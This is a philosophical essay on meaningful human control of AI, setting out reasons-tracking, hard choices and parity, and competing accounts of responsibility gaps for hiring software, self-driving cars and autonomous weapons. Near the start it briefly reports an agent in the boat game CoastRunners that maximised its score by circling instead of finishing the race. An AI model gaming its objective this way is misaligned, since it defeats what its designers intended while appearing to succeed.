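Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system might be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values.

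A system can go wrong by following instructions too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Gabriel also describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. A system that followed a person's intentions would do what she meant. Her revealed preferences are what her choices suggest she wants, but as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, clicking on a link doesn't show that the link benefits her or reflects her values. *Position* (2024) repeats further objections, including that people have preferences about how others behave and that they adapt their preferences to their circumstances.

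Interests and values are the items on Gabriel's list closest to normative reasons, because a person can be mistaken about what is good for her or what is right. The list does not include programmes or strategies. Gabriel prefers principles that combine the items systematically, rather than leaving the choice between them to each setting. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. Kozlovski's broad use of "reason" requires similar principles, since the people in a setting may disagree about what is relevant there.

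Alignment is still different from tracking. A system that acts on excellent principles would be well aligned, but it would fail the tracing condition if nobody involved understood those principles or took responsibility for them.

### Law or the clarinet

Kozlovski's main argument is that even after designers have settled which reasons are relevant, those reasons often do not determine what to do. He starts from the view that a choice is rational because of how the options compare in some respect. Sushi may be tastier than pizza, for example, but it is not simply better. On this view, a person should choose the option that is better in the respect that matters, and can pick at random if the two are equally good.

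Raz described a person who must make an irreversible choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Raz thought that if neither career is better, nobody could seriously believe that they are therefore exactly equal in value.

A standard argument in this literature supports him. Suppose someone is torn between a legal career and a musical one. Adding £500 to the legal salary would make the legal career better than it was. If the two careers were equally good to begin with, the better-paid legal career would also have to be better than the musical one. But she would not normally find that the extra £500 settled the question. If she is right about that, the original two careers were not equally good.

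In some cases one career must really be better and she just doesn't know which, since nobody can foresee a whole career. But the same pattern appears when choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A small improvement to the tea may not make it tastier than the coffee, and it would be odd to tell someone who has tried both that she doesn't know which she finds tastier.

Raz calls options *incommensurate* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Kozlovski calls such a case *reasons underdetermination* and distinguishes it from *incommensurability*, which is the lack of a common unit of measurement. The volumes of two cylinders are commensurable because the formula πr²h gives both in the same unit. People can often rank options that they cannot measure. There is no unit of justice, so two immigration policies are incommensurable with respect to justice, but a policy that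 rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with unbiased quotas.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options are *on a par*, a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equal. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she denies that the typical hard choice is hard because of ignorance, incommensurable values or options that cannot be compared. On her view, a career in law and a career as a clarinettist can be compared, and they are on a par.

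She had defended the possibility of such comparisons in 2002 with the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, so the two can be compared. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. One small improvement does not seem enough to make comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics distrust arguments built from many small steps, because one could use the same pattern to show that removing single grains of sand never destroys a heap.

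### Sharpening the standard or committing oneself

The problem may be vagueness, as it is with the heap. It may be unclear whether Alex is balder than Bobby because "balder" could refer to the number of hairs or to how much scalp is visible. Once people adopt one of these definitions, the question has an answer. Philosophers call this *precisification*. Similarly, a standard for "a better career" could give more weight to security or to creative work, and a person could choose between law and music by adopting either standard.

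This gives her an answer, but the choice between acceptable standards is arbitrary. Law ranks above music if she adopts the standard that favours security, and below it if she adopts the other. She has replaced the choice between law and music with a choice between standards.

Chang thinks a person can instead *commit* herself to one option. By committing to music, she gives herself a new reason to pursue it, and music becomes what she has most reason to choose. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* illustrates this with relationships. Someone for whom Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par may commit to Harry, which makes him the best partner for her. If she instead *drifts* into a relationship with him, he is still no better a partner for her than the others.

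Whether people can create reasons like this is controversial. If committing to music were enough to make it the best choice, a person could seemingly justify any decision by feeling strongly about it. Chang avoids this problem by limiting the power to options that are already on a par, so a commitment cannot make it rational to choose a plainly worse career.

### Why the earlier proposals leave the choice open

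Veluwenkamp's amended condition allows any option when the normative reasons do not settle the choice. In such cases, a careers program would satisfy the condition whether it tossed a coin or always recommended law.

A moral operational design domain removes some reasons from consideration, but those that remain may still leave several options open. A careers program that has to ignore an applicant's ethnicity and her parents' wishes still has to compare a secure income with a life in music. Designers could exclude more reasons until only one option had any support, but they would then be making the choice themselves by leaving out relevant reasons.

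Kozlovski considers a version of the proximity scale that assigns each reason a number, its "proximity value", so that a system could always compare two reasons. He objects that this would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. His example is an officer who has to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have dealt with mutinies through negotiation, harsh punishment and sometimes execution. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and Kozlovski finds it absurd to suppose that a calculation could reveal the best response.

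The lack of a unit of measurement does not by itself refute the scale, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only need to rank reasons, and Kozlovski's example of immigration policies shows that people can rank things they cannot measure. But the scale ranks reasons by distance, not importance, so it cannot show that deterring future mutinies should take priority over getting the unit through the week.

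### Explaining a choice that could have gone the other way

Tracing also becomes harder, because a responsible person often has to explain a decision. In Kozlovski's example, a meal planner recommends a banana for dessert because it is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the sweetness of a pear. The system answers no and repeats that the banana is creamy, which is a reason to choose the banana but not a reason to prefer it to the pear.

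The same explanation would be alarming in a hospital. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, and the reasons do not settle whether A or B should have it. If the doctor tells B's family that A is younger, they can reply that B has more children. Kozlovski thinks the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the system made before she can answer for the decision. If she does not know, the decision may also not reflect any of her own value judgements. He fears that a doctor who sees good reasons on both sides will be less inclined to challenge the recommendation.

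Blame is less of a problem. Knowing that the system did not rely on a bad reason, such as A's race, may be enough to judge whether the doctor did something wrong. She would not be at fault for choosing either of two acceptable patients.

But a human doctor who made the choice alone would face the same difficulty. If there is no reason to prefer A to B, she cannot give one, and inventing one would be dishonest. She can still explain how the decision was made. She might say that both patients had an equally defensible claim and that the hospital draws lots in such cases. That answer is true, and B's family could accept it as fair, even though it does not show that A was the better choice. A system can support such an answer only if it records that there was no reason to prefer either patient.

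### Whether the system takes something from the person

Chang thinks it matters a great deal who settles an open choice. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that people who let AI choose for them would become the version of themselves that AI wants, just as they might become the version their parents want. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* asks whether people should want AI to optimise their lives even if developers fix its technical faults. This worry can arise even when a careers program makes no mistake in telling someone to study law. The person still loses the chance to decide what kind of life to have, and may never learn that the chance existed.

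If a million students used the program and it always resolved such cases in favour of law, there would be fewer musicians, though no single recommendation would be unreasonable.

This does not rule out letting a system settle an open choice. Few people mind if a waiter picks their dessert, and a person can also make an important decision by handing it over. Like the coin-tosser in Fischer and Ravizza's account, she could let a program choose her career and still take responsibility for the result, but only if she knew that the reasons left the choice open. If the program presents law as the best option, she will wrongly believe that the reasons settled a choice the program made.

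Chang wants systems to recognise hard choices and pass them to people. She leads a project on AI design that, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, has a grant from the British research funder UKRI. Recognising such choices is difficult. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents which optimise for several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurability.

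Suppose a program scores a career in law 8 for security and 4 for creative satisfaction, and a career playing the clarinet 4 for security and 8 for creative satisfaction. With equal weights, each career gets an overall score of 6. If law's security score rises to 8.1, its overall score becomes 6.05 and the program recommends law. Any improvement would break the tie for the program, but a person torn between the two careers would remain undecided after such a small one.

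A designer could allow a range of weights. If security may count for anything between 40 and 60 per cent, law scores higher at 60 (6.4 to 5.6) and the clarinet scores higher at 40. The small improvement does not change this, so the program could report that the choice is open. This is only a partial remedy, because somebody still has to choose the range, and the program would give the same report if there were a correct weight that its designers did not know.

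Asking a person is not always practical either. Wang considers human involvement insufficient in many environments, and Kozlovski notes that if open cases are common, a system that declined to make recommendations in them might not be very useful. A car with two equally defensible ways to avoid a crash should take one without consulting anyone.

The right way to make an open choice therefore depends on the setting, which gives pluralism some support that Kozlovski does not claim. A person choosing her own career should be able to commit herself to one option. Commitment would be a poor way to allocate organs, because whether B gets a liver should not depend on the kind of person the doctor wants to be. A lottery is fairer there, and in the car the quickest method will do.

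### Whether designers can use it

Pluralism gives designers a test only if, before using a system, they write down which considerations govern each kind of decision, which ones the system must ignore, and what it should do if the reasons leave the choice open. They could then test the system by changing one consideration at a time. For example, a car should change its route if the passenger gives a new destination, but not if she reveals why she wants to go there. It should slow down in the rain whatever she intends. A car that fails any of these checks does not track the reasons on its list, and its maker cannot change the list afterwards to make the car pass.

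Passing would not show that the list is right. A manufacturer could list only the passenger's convenience and build a car that responds to it perfectly. To criticise that list, one has to appeal to a normative reason, namely that pedestrians' safety matters whether or not the manufacturer lists it. Kozlovski's own example also relies on normative reasons, since the passenger's destination differs from her wish to cause a traffic jam in that there are good reasons to respect only the destination.

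Pluralists can accept this without giving up their view. Normative reasons may determine what a system should track, which may be an instruction in one setting and a law in another. Veluwenkamp would then be right about how to justify the choice of what to track, and Kozlovski would be right about how varied those things should be. They would still disagree about whether to call an instruction a reason, but a designer could build the same car on either view.

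## Responsibility gaps and the kind of control each account calls for

Which reasons a machine tracks also matters after it has harmed someone, because different accounts of control suggest different tests of who is responsible. A person might be responsible because the machine carried out her intention, because it served one of her goals, because she could foresee the harm, or because she was in charge of a system that responds to reasons. She can easily pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, an engineer who releases a delivery robot may foresee that it will eventually knock somebody over, though she does not intend this and it serves no goal of hers.

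The tests are hard to compare because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Herbert and the hiring program

Kozlovski separates three of these meanings with a story about Herbert, an executive who has the final say over a company's hiring. Herbert offers a post to Abigail and turns down April, who complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity. A panel investigates and concludes that Herbert is responsible for the discrimination. The panel might mean any of the following:

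- *Accountability*: Herbert knew enough and had enough control to deserve blame, and he has no excuse.
- *Answerability*: Herbert is the person who can explain or justify the decision.
- *Attributability*: the decision reflects who Herbert is and what he values.

If Herbert was prejudiced and knew what he was doing, he is responsible in all three senses. When he relies on software, he can be responsible in some senses but not others. In a version that Kozlovski quotes from Baum, Mantel and colleagues' *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Herbert excludes April because a hiring program recommends it. The program is biased against Black women, but its accreditation gives him good grounds for believing otherwise. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot inspect the program's reasoning.

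Baum, Mantel and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description. Herbert knew that he was rejecting April, but he was in no position to know that he was rejecting her for being a Black woman. Kozlovski takes this to mean that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination.

He is still answerable up to a point. He can tell April why he trusted the program, but not why it ranked her low, which is what she wants to know. As for attributability, the decision reveals little about his character beyond a willingness to leave such matters to a machine. All this depends on how good his reasons for trusting the program were. If he had watched it turn down one well-qualified Black woman after another, its accreditation would no longer excuse him.

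### Whether an explanation would help

Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that people who make decisions with the help of AI often need software that gives reasons for its recommendations. In their example, if the program had shown Herbert that it marked April down for belonging to a society of Black engineers, he could have seen that this was a bad reason and overruled the recommendation.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps. It is not sufficient because an explanation may come only after the event, and only a few specialists may be able to follow it. Many people also contribute to what a complex system does, and understanding the algorithm does not show which of them should have prevented the harm or give any of them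 the means to do so.

They think it is not always necessary because a person can be responsible for using a system that she knows nobody can explain. A military commander may deploy a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable, and the weapon may then kill innocent civilians. The head of a road safety agency may allow a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. Both can be responsible because they could and should have known better.

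Unlike the commander, Herbert had good reason to trust the program. The 2021 argument therefore points to whoever decided that the company should use a program nobody there could inspect, and doesn't show that Herbert is to blame. Baum, Mantel and colleagues want someone to be directly responsible for each particular decision, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are often satisfied if someone is responsible for the decision to use the system. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on whether April is owed an explanation of her own case.

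In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose another way to manage without explanations. They accept that opaque medical software creates responsibility gaps, and suggest that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors they are not strictly to blame for. A hospital could do this by promising patients that it will answer for its diagnostic software. This gives patients someone to turn to, but agreeing to answer for a machine does not give a person any control over it.

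### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who also devised the proximity scale, distinguish four responsibility gaps rather than one, so they doubt that explanations are enough to close them. Learning machines make some of these gaps worse but did not create them. A large bureaucracy can also do harm without any one official being to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

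The *culpability gap* is the one that worried Matthias and Sparrow. Suppose a self-driving car causes an avoidable crash. One company built the car, a second supplied its digital systems, and a third supplied the machine learning, which draws on data from thousands of other drivers. One agency set the standards and another licensed the driver. Each may have done something wrong and still have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted how their contributions would combine.

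Tracking could help here by widening the search for people to blame. After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened but did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too simple. Uber intended to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and the Arizona authorities let it do so because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both plans influenced what the car did, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least provisionally, to attribute some culpability to the people behind those plans.

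The *moral accountability gap* concerns the ordinary explanations people ask each other for, such as why they were late or turned down a job, often without meaning to blame anyone. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient why she thinks he is ill. Tracking helps only to a limited extent. A good medical explanation exists if the program responds to signs of disease in the scan, but not if it responds to the make of the scanner. The doctor can give that explanation only if she knows about it, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci rely here on tracing.

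The *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. Case managers who dealt with citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data, who often work for private firms. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has described contractors for American states who could not or would not say why their systems had made mistakes over welfare benefits. Under a tracking condition, an agency would at least have to list the reasons that ought to affect a claim. A claimant could then point out that the software had left one out, but the contractor would still not have to explain why.

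The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties to prevent harm and do good, while the other gaps concern who answers for harm already done. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who does not recognise her obligation because she sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern. Soldiers with a new weapon may recognise their obligations but still break the law because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

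Designers who have to identify everyone's relevant reasons are more likely to notice when those reasons conflict, and the manager might discover this way that privacy is her concern after all. Identifying reasons would do little for the soldiers, who already know what they ought to do but need the training and support that the tracing condition requires.

### Control through orders

A commander's orders may provide a simpler basis for responsibility than a machine's response to reasons. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, considers a drone that has orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. Himmelreich says that such a case involves a responsibility gap if and only if:

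1. an agent that can decide and act, but cannot be morally responsible, does something;
2. nobody is responsible for it;
3. a human being who had done the same thing would be responsible.

The first condition excludes floods and landslides. Himmelreich argues that the drone does not satisfy the second, or at least not for the usual reason, which is that the commander had no control. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

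1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur;
2. if she did not give the order, the outcome would not occur.

Both statements must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so it is not enough that her order makes the outcome more likely. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Himmelreich takes the idea of tracking from Nozick, but in Himmelreich's version an outcome tracks an order. The weapon doesn't have to respond to moral reasons, but the link between order and outcome has to be very reliable.

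If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls whether it bombs the compound. Suppose she instead sends a drone on patrol and it bombs a target. She does not control whether it bombs that target, because given the same order in a similar situation, it might have bombed a different one or none. Himmelreich calls the bombing of that target a *particular outcome*. The commander does control a *probabilistic outcome*, namely that the drone is on patrol and either bombs something or does not.

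Many people would still want to hold her responsible for the particular bombing. Himmelreich points out that she cannot be responsible for it if responsibility requires control and she has no control over the bombing. Some philosophers give up the requirement, for instance because they think people can be responsible for how their actions happen to turn out. Himmelreich keeps it and concludes that she is responsible for taking a risk. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two people at random. The killer has no control over which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

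Unlike the killer, a commander may have good intentions, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue case. An injured climber will die without help. The head of the rescue team sends rangers, although everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. This is the opposite of what she hoped for, but people can still ask her to justify the decision. She is also to blame if she was negligent or reckless. In the terms of the hiring case, Himmelreich has shown that such a person is answerable but has left open whether she is accountable.

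He also considers the reply that the commander could not have foreseen the bombing. He answers that any weapon can mistake a target, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction, so she could foresee that something like this might happen. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security research institute, similarly argues that if politicians and commanders knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable, its unpredictability does not rule out their moral responsibility, though there may be a gap in the law.

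The probabilistic outcome is a weak point in Himmelreich's account. The drone either bombs something or does not, whatever happens, so controlling this outcome just means controlling whether the drone goes on patrol. The killer's case is different because one of his victims is certain to die. One commander's drone might attack the wrong people on every second patrol and another's on one patrol in ten thousand, yet on Himmelreich's definition the two commanders have the same control. They differ in the size of the risk they took, which depends on how well each drone responds to facts such as a white flag. Himmelreich's account explains why a commander has to answer for the patrol, but judging her answer also requires knowing what the drone tracks.

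Himmelreich's definition also places no condition on the content of the order. Suppose a weapon shells the nearest village whenever anyone orders it to guard a bridge. By this definition, the commander controls whether it shells the village, even if she doesn't know about the fault. Himmelreich allows for this because he wants control to cover unintended results, but such control can justify blame only when combined with knowledge.

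### Machines that serve human goals

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, but denies that they act independently of people, because humans start, supervise and manage them. He therefore describes their behaviour as a collaboration in which the human is in charge, much as an officer is in charge of subordinates. If he is right, an investigator should ask whose goals the machine was serving and who was supervising it, and will usually be able to identify someone.

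Some philosophers object that collaboration requires capacities current machines lack. In their view, a person who uses a self-driving car is responsible in the same way as someone using any other tool. The objection makes little difference to who is responsible, because the supervisor and the user are usually the same person.

A more serious difficulty is that a machine can serve several people's goals at once. The passenger at the blocked exit wanted to be home by seven, so her car took the country lanes. If it injures a cyclist there by passing too close, her goal explains why the car was on that road but hardly makes her responsible for how it overtakes. The manufacturer is a better candidate because it can change how the car overtakes with a software update, and the car also serves the manufacturer's commercial goals. Supervision therefore matters more than goals, and an account has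 to specify which part of the machine's behaviour each person supervises. Himmelreich notes that Nyholm does not claim to offer a fully worked-out theory.

These tests give different results for Herbert, though none of their authors applies them to him.

| What makes a person responsible | How it applies to April's rejection | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An intention that the system carried out | Nobody intended to exclude Black women | Apparently nobody |
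| An order | The rejection took effect only because Herbert approved it | Herbert, at least for relying on the program |
| A goal that the system served under supervision | The program helped to fill a post | Herbert and his employer |
| Foresight | Herbert had no reason to suspect a bias, but its makers may have had | Possibly the makers or the accrediting body |
| A system that answers to reasons | Neither the program nor Herbert responded to April's merits | Not settled by this failure alone |

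Anyone who looks for the intention behind a machine's action will find responsibility gaps everywhere, because machines often do things that nobody intended. They will find hardly any gaps if they look for goals instead, but only because so many people's goals are involved. The last row is the only one that identifies a fault in the system before it identifies a person. Facts that count in favour of April do not by themselves show who should have acted on them.

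### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that this fault is the real problem and that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, when a machine causes harm, either the harm is blameless and nobody escapes blame they deserve, or somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, is indirectly to blame.

They think people should worry instead about machines that are too dangerous. A machine has causal control over its behaviour, meaning that its own processes produce it. It does not have guidance control, but its makers can build it to imitate a responsible person's sensitivity to reasons. If it falls so far short of this that the risk it poses is morally unacceptable, there is a *control gap*.

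Control gaps and blame are independent. The hiring program has a control gap whether or not anyone should have discovered its bias. A careful company may build a car that responds to cyclists as well as anyone could reasonably demand, yet the car may still kill a cyclist who falls in front of it. In that case, no one is to blame and there is no control gap. A drunk safety driver, by contrast, is to blame for a crash that a badly designed car also helped to cause. Once a court convicts the driver, there is no responsibility gap, but the control gap remains in the other cars of that model still on the road.

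A defender of responsibility gaps can appeal to Himmelreich's third condition. A human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would deserve blame, so something seems to be missing if a drone does the same and nobody deserves blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have to deny that the comparison makes blame appropriate. Their denial seems right when everyone involved took proper care, since the pilot deserves blame for his own choice and no person made that choice in the drone's case. It is harder to accept when many people were each slightly careless, because their small shares of indirect blame may not add up to anything like the blame the pilot would deserve.

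In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective because philosophers have defined it in incompatible ways. He proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. Herbert's case plausibly involves both, because April may be unable to find out who is responsible for the bias, and the people with the power to correct it may not be the ones who ought to have that power.

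### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers had already rejected responsibility gaps for different reasons. Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that nobody may be culpable for some of the harm that autonomous weapons do, but deny that this is new or troubling. Society already accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Simpson and Müller require a new technology to reduce the overall risk and keep the risk to each person to a minimum, with a tolerance for failure as low as is technologically feasible. If it meets these standards, they hold that the remaining accidents wrong nobody.

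Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. They object that the comparison assumes what needs to be shown, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for a machine whose behaviour results from the work of many firms. They also fear that a test of what is "technologically feasible" would leave a moral decision to engineers. Courts faced a similar problem in medical negligence cases, and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of proper treatment because they found that those opinions can be unreasonable or serve the profession. This is a good objection to letting experts set the tolerance level, but a society that has set the level fairly can still accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

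Insisting on clear responsibility may lead to more deaths. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, wants the moral burden of killing to remain with the people who decide when and how to use force. But he thinks that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system in favour of a predictable but less discriminating human process may also have dirty hands. If the system would have spared the civilians who were killed, knowing who is responsible is little comfort to their families.

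Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017) argue that people's everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to accommodate the new technology. Tigard (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by observing that responsibility takes several forms, and that where one does not apply, another often will. Herbert, for example, is answerable without being accountable. Tigard even thinks people can hold the machine itself responsible in some ways.

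Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, gives a reason to resist this last step. She holds that being responsible means taking part in a practice where people make demands on each other and answer them. Machines cannot take part because they cannot feel remorse or recognise another person as their equal. An engineer can correct a faulty program, but April would not regard the correction as an apology.

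In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace part of this disagreement to a debate much older than AI, about how much reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude matter to responsibility. If a person is responsible only when it would be fitting for others to resent her, then there seems to be a gap when people feel resentment but no one is a fitting target for it. A philosopher who gives these attitudes a smaller role may see the same case as an accident that disappoints its victims but leaves no responsibility gap.

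### Whether gaps would be bad

Königs (2022) argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps occur, and that even if they do occur, it is not obvious why anyone should mind. He disputes the two main worries, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules of conduct in war. Himmelreich also hesitates to call gaps a problem in themselves. His own definition covers animals, so a bear killing a hiker creates a responsibility gap, but hardly anyone finds that gap morally disturbing.

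Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give three reasons to worry about responsibility gaps. People who can count on a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and the wish to blame someone may lead to scapegoating. The compensation problem is the easiest to remedy without blaming anyone, for example through an insurance fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that such schemes can make matters worse by drawing attention away from prevention, especially if a rich company can simply pay. They offer no data on whether companies actually become careless.

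Even if Königs is right about culpability, his argument has less force against the other gaps. A woman who has lost her benefits through a software error needs to know what went wrong so that she can appeal, whether or not anyone deserves blame for the error.

### What tracking is for if there are no gaps

Philosophers introduced the tracking condition to prevent responsibility gaps. In a note to his 2022 paper, Veluwenkamp says the condition would matter even if there were no such gaps, because designers would still have to make sure that the *correct* person has the control that responsibility requires. A company could put one poorly paid operator in charge of fifty delivery robots and train her well enough that she is responsible for whatever they do. There would be no gap, but the company would have placed the burden on someone who cannot change the robots' software or their schedule.

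The sceptics' own proposals also need something like tracking. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level concerns how often a machine may go wrong, and counting its errors requires a standard for what it should have responded to. For a weapon, this includes signs of surrender and the presence of civilians. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp need the same standard to identify a control gap. In both cases, the relevant reasons are normative. A hiring program that perfectly carried out a prejudiced employer's wishes would still turn April away, even though it tracked his intentions and it would be easy to identify who was to blame.

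## Whether tracking can show who is responsible

April's qualifications were a reason to consider her for the job, and the hiring program did not respond to them. It is not obvious whose reason this was. Herbert had reason to take her qualifications seriously, but so did the program's makers and the body that accredited it. In the second half of his 2022 paper, Veluwenkamp argues that this problem can affect any system that has to track normative reasons. Slightly reworded, his argument is:

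1. An account of meaningful human control should show who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in showing this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they hold for anyone, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

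Classical utilitarianism is such a theory. It requires people to do whatever produces the most happiness, no matter whose. If the argument succeeds, a utilitarian engineer cannot accept the framework as its defenders first presented it. The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first explains why defenders wanted tracking to help with responsibility.

### Whether anyone is responsible, and whether we can know

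Veluwenkamp separates the worry about whether the appropriate person is responsible when a system causes harm from the worry about whether anyone can know who that person is. People often conflate the two. Suppose an engineer switches off a delivery robot's side sensor to save battery power, and the robot knocks someone over. She is responsible, but if forty people had access to the software and nobody kept a log, the company may never find out that it was her. Veluwenkamp attributes this kind of uncertainty to the number of people who work on such systems and to the opacity of machine learning. He adds that someone who doubts that responsibility gaps exist can ask the same two questions about control.

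He thinks an answer to Sparrow has to address both worries, because the rules of war require that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths. As an example of an inadequate answer, he imagines an account on which a weapon is under meaningful human control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Such a weapon could still kill somebody unjustly, and the account would not help establish who was responsible.

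This is convincing, but it supports only a modest version of the first premise. A theory of control can only state what makes a person responsible. An investigator still needs the facts to apply it, and no theory can supply those if the log is missing. The demand also applies to the account as a whole, not to each of its conditions. The casualty account fails because nothing in it refers to a person, whereas the framework's tracing condition does.

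### What defenders expect from tracking

Veluwenkamp supports the second premise with two quotations. In one, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the people who hold the reasons makes it possible to determine who controls a system and to what extent. They don't mention responsibility there, but they want people to have control largely so that someone remains responsible.

The other quotation comes from the paper on lorry convoys, where Calvert and colleagues write that drivers are "fully responsible for what the vehicle does" to the extent that it responds to their intentions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the passage is about ordinary operational control, which a driver exercises by steering and braking. Calvert and colleagues write in the next sentence that meaningful human control requires more.

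Their verdicts on John's convoy are better evidence. The head of the company, Mr Bos, fires all the drivers who arrived late, because each of them could have turned the wheel and taken the correct exit. Calvert and colleagues find this too simple. The lorries drive only 0.3 seconds apart, so the one in front blocks almost the whole view, and a driver may need up to 20 seconds to understand the traffic well again. The lorries also weren't built to respond to the following drivers' plan to reach the port. Calvert and colleagues conclude that these drivers lacked meaningful human control and might not be fully responsible for the direction their lorries took. A failure of tracking therefore partly excuses a driver. Calvert and colleagues consider John responsible, other things being equal, but only after checking that he also met the tracing condition.

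They add in a footnote that control is only one possible requirement for responsibility, but that people with different degrees of control would probably have different degrees of responsibility. Kozlovski likewise calls tracking "closely connected" to assigning responsibility, but discusses responsibility gaps under the heading of tracing. So defenders give tracking a role in assigning responsibility, though usually not the only one.

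The problem in the third premise applies only to normative reasons, because intentions and plans belong to particular people. A defender who does not accept Veluwenkamp's case for normative reasons can therefore reject the conclusion. The argument mainly concerns those who accept his case but still expect tracking to identify the responsible person.

### Driving to one's mother

The philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons in 1970. He first called them subjective and objective reasons, until Derek Parfit convinced him that the newer names were better. Nagel's test is to state the reason in general terms, with the letter *p* standing for whoever has it. The reason is agent-relative if the description of what counts in favour of the action has to mention *p*, and agent-neutral otherwise.

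Veluwenkamp gives the example of having a reason to drive to his mother. If he has this reason because she is *his* mother, it is agent-relative, since the general statement is that *p* has a reason to visit *p*'s mother. If his reason is instead that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger if that produced as much happiness.

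He also gives the example of driving carefully to avoid accidents, and explains that anyone else in the same circumstances would have the same reason. This does not distinguish agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons, because anyone else with a mother would also have a reason to visit their own mother. Nagel regarded both kinds of reason as universal, but they differ in the aims they give people. An agent-neutral reason to promote happiness gives everyone the same aim, while the reason to visit one's mother gives each person a different one.

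The difference affects what people ought to do. Suppose a woman can prevent a gang from stealing five cars, but only by stealing one herself. A reason to reduce theft overall favours stealing the car, while a reason not to steal anything *herself* counts against it. Deontologists, who think some actions are wrong even when they have the best results, typically say that her reason not to steal is agent-relative. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have called this irrational, and many versions of their theory accept only agent-neutral reasons. Some philosophers would not call a theory consequentialist if it accepted any other kind.

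### Whose reason is the child's life?

If utilitarianism is true and a self-driving car is approaching a child in the road, the child's life is as much a reason for the car's designer as for its operator. An investigator using tracking to find the responsible person would list the reasons of everyone involved and see whose reasons the car responded to, but the lists would be identical. The car would respond to everyone's reasons if it braked and to no one's if it did not. Veluwenkamp concludes that no set of normative reasons would belong to only one of these people.

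Deontologists may face this difficulty as well as utilitarians. Many deontologists think some reasons are agent-neutral, and the reason to protect a stranger's life is a plausible example. Even someone who believes that promises and family ties create agent-relative reasons may therefore face it when a machine injures a stranger.

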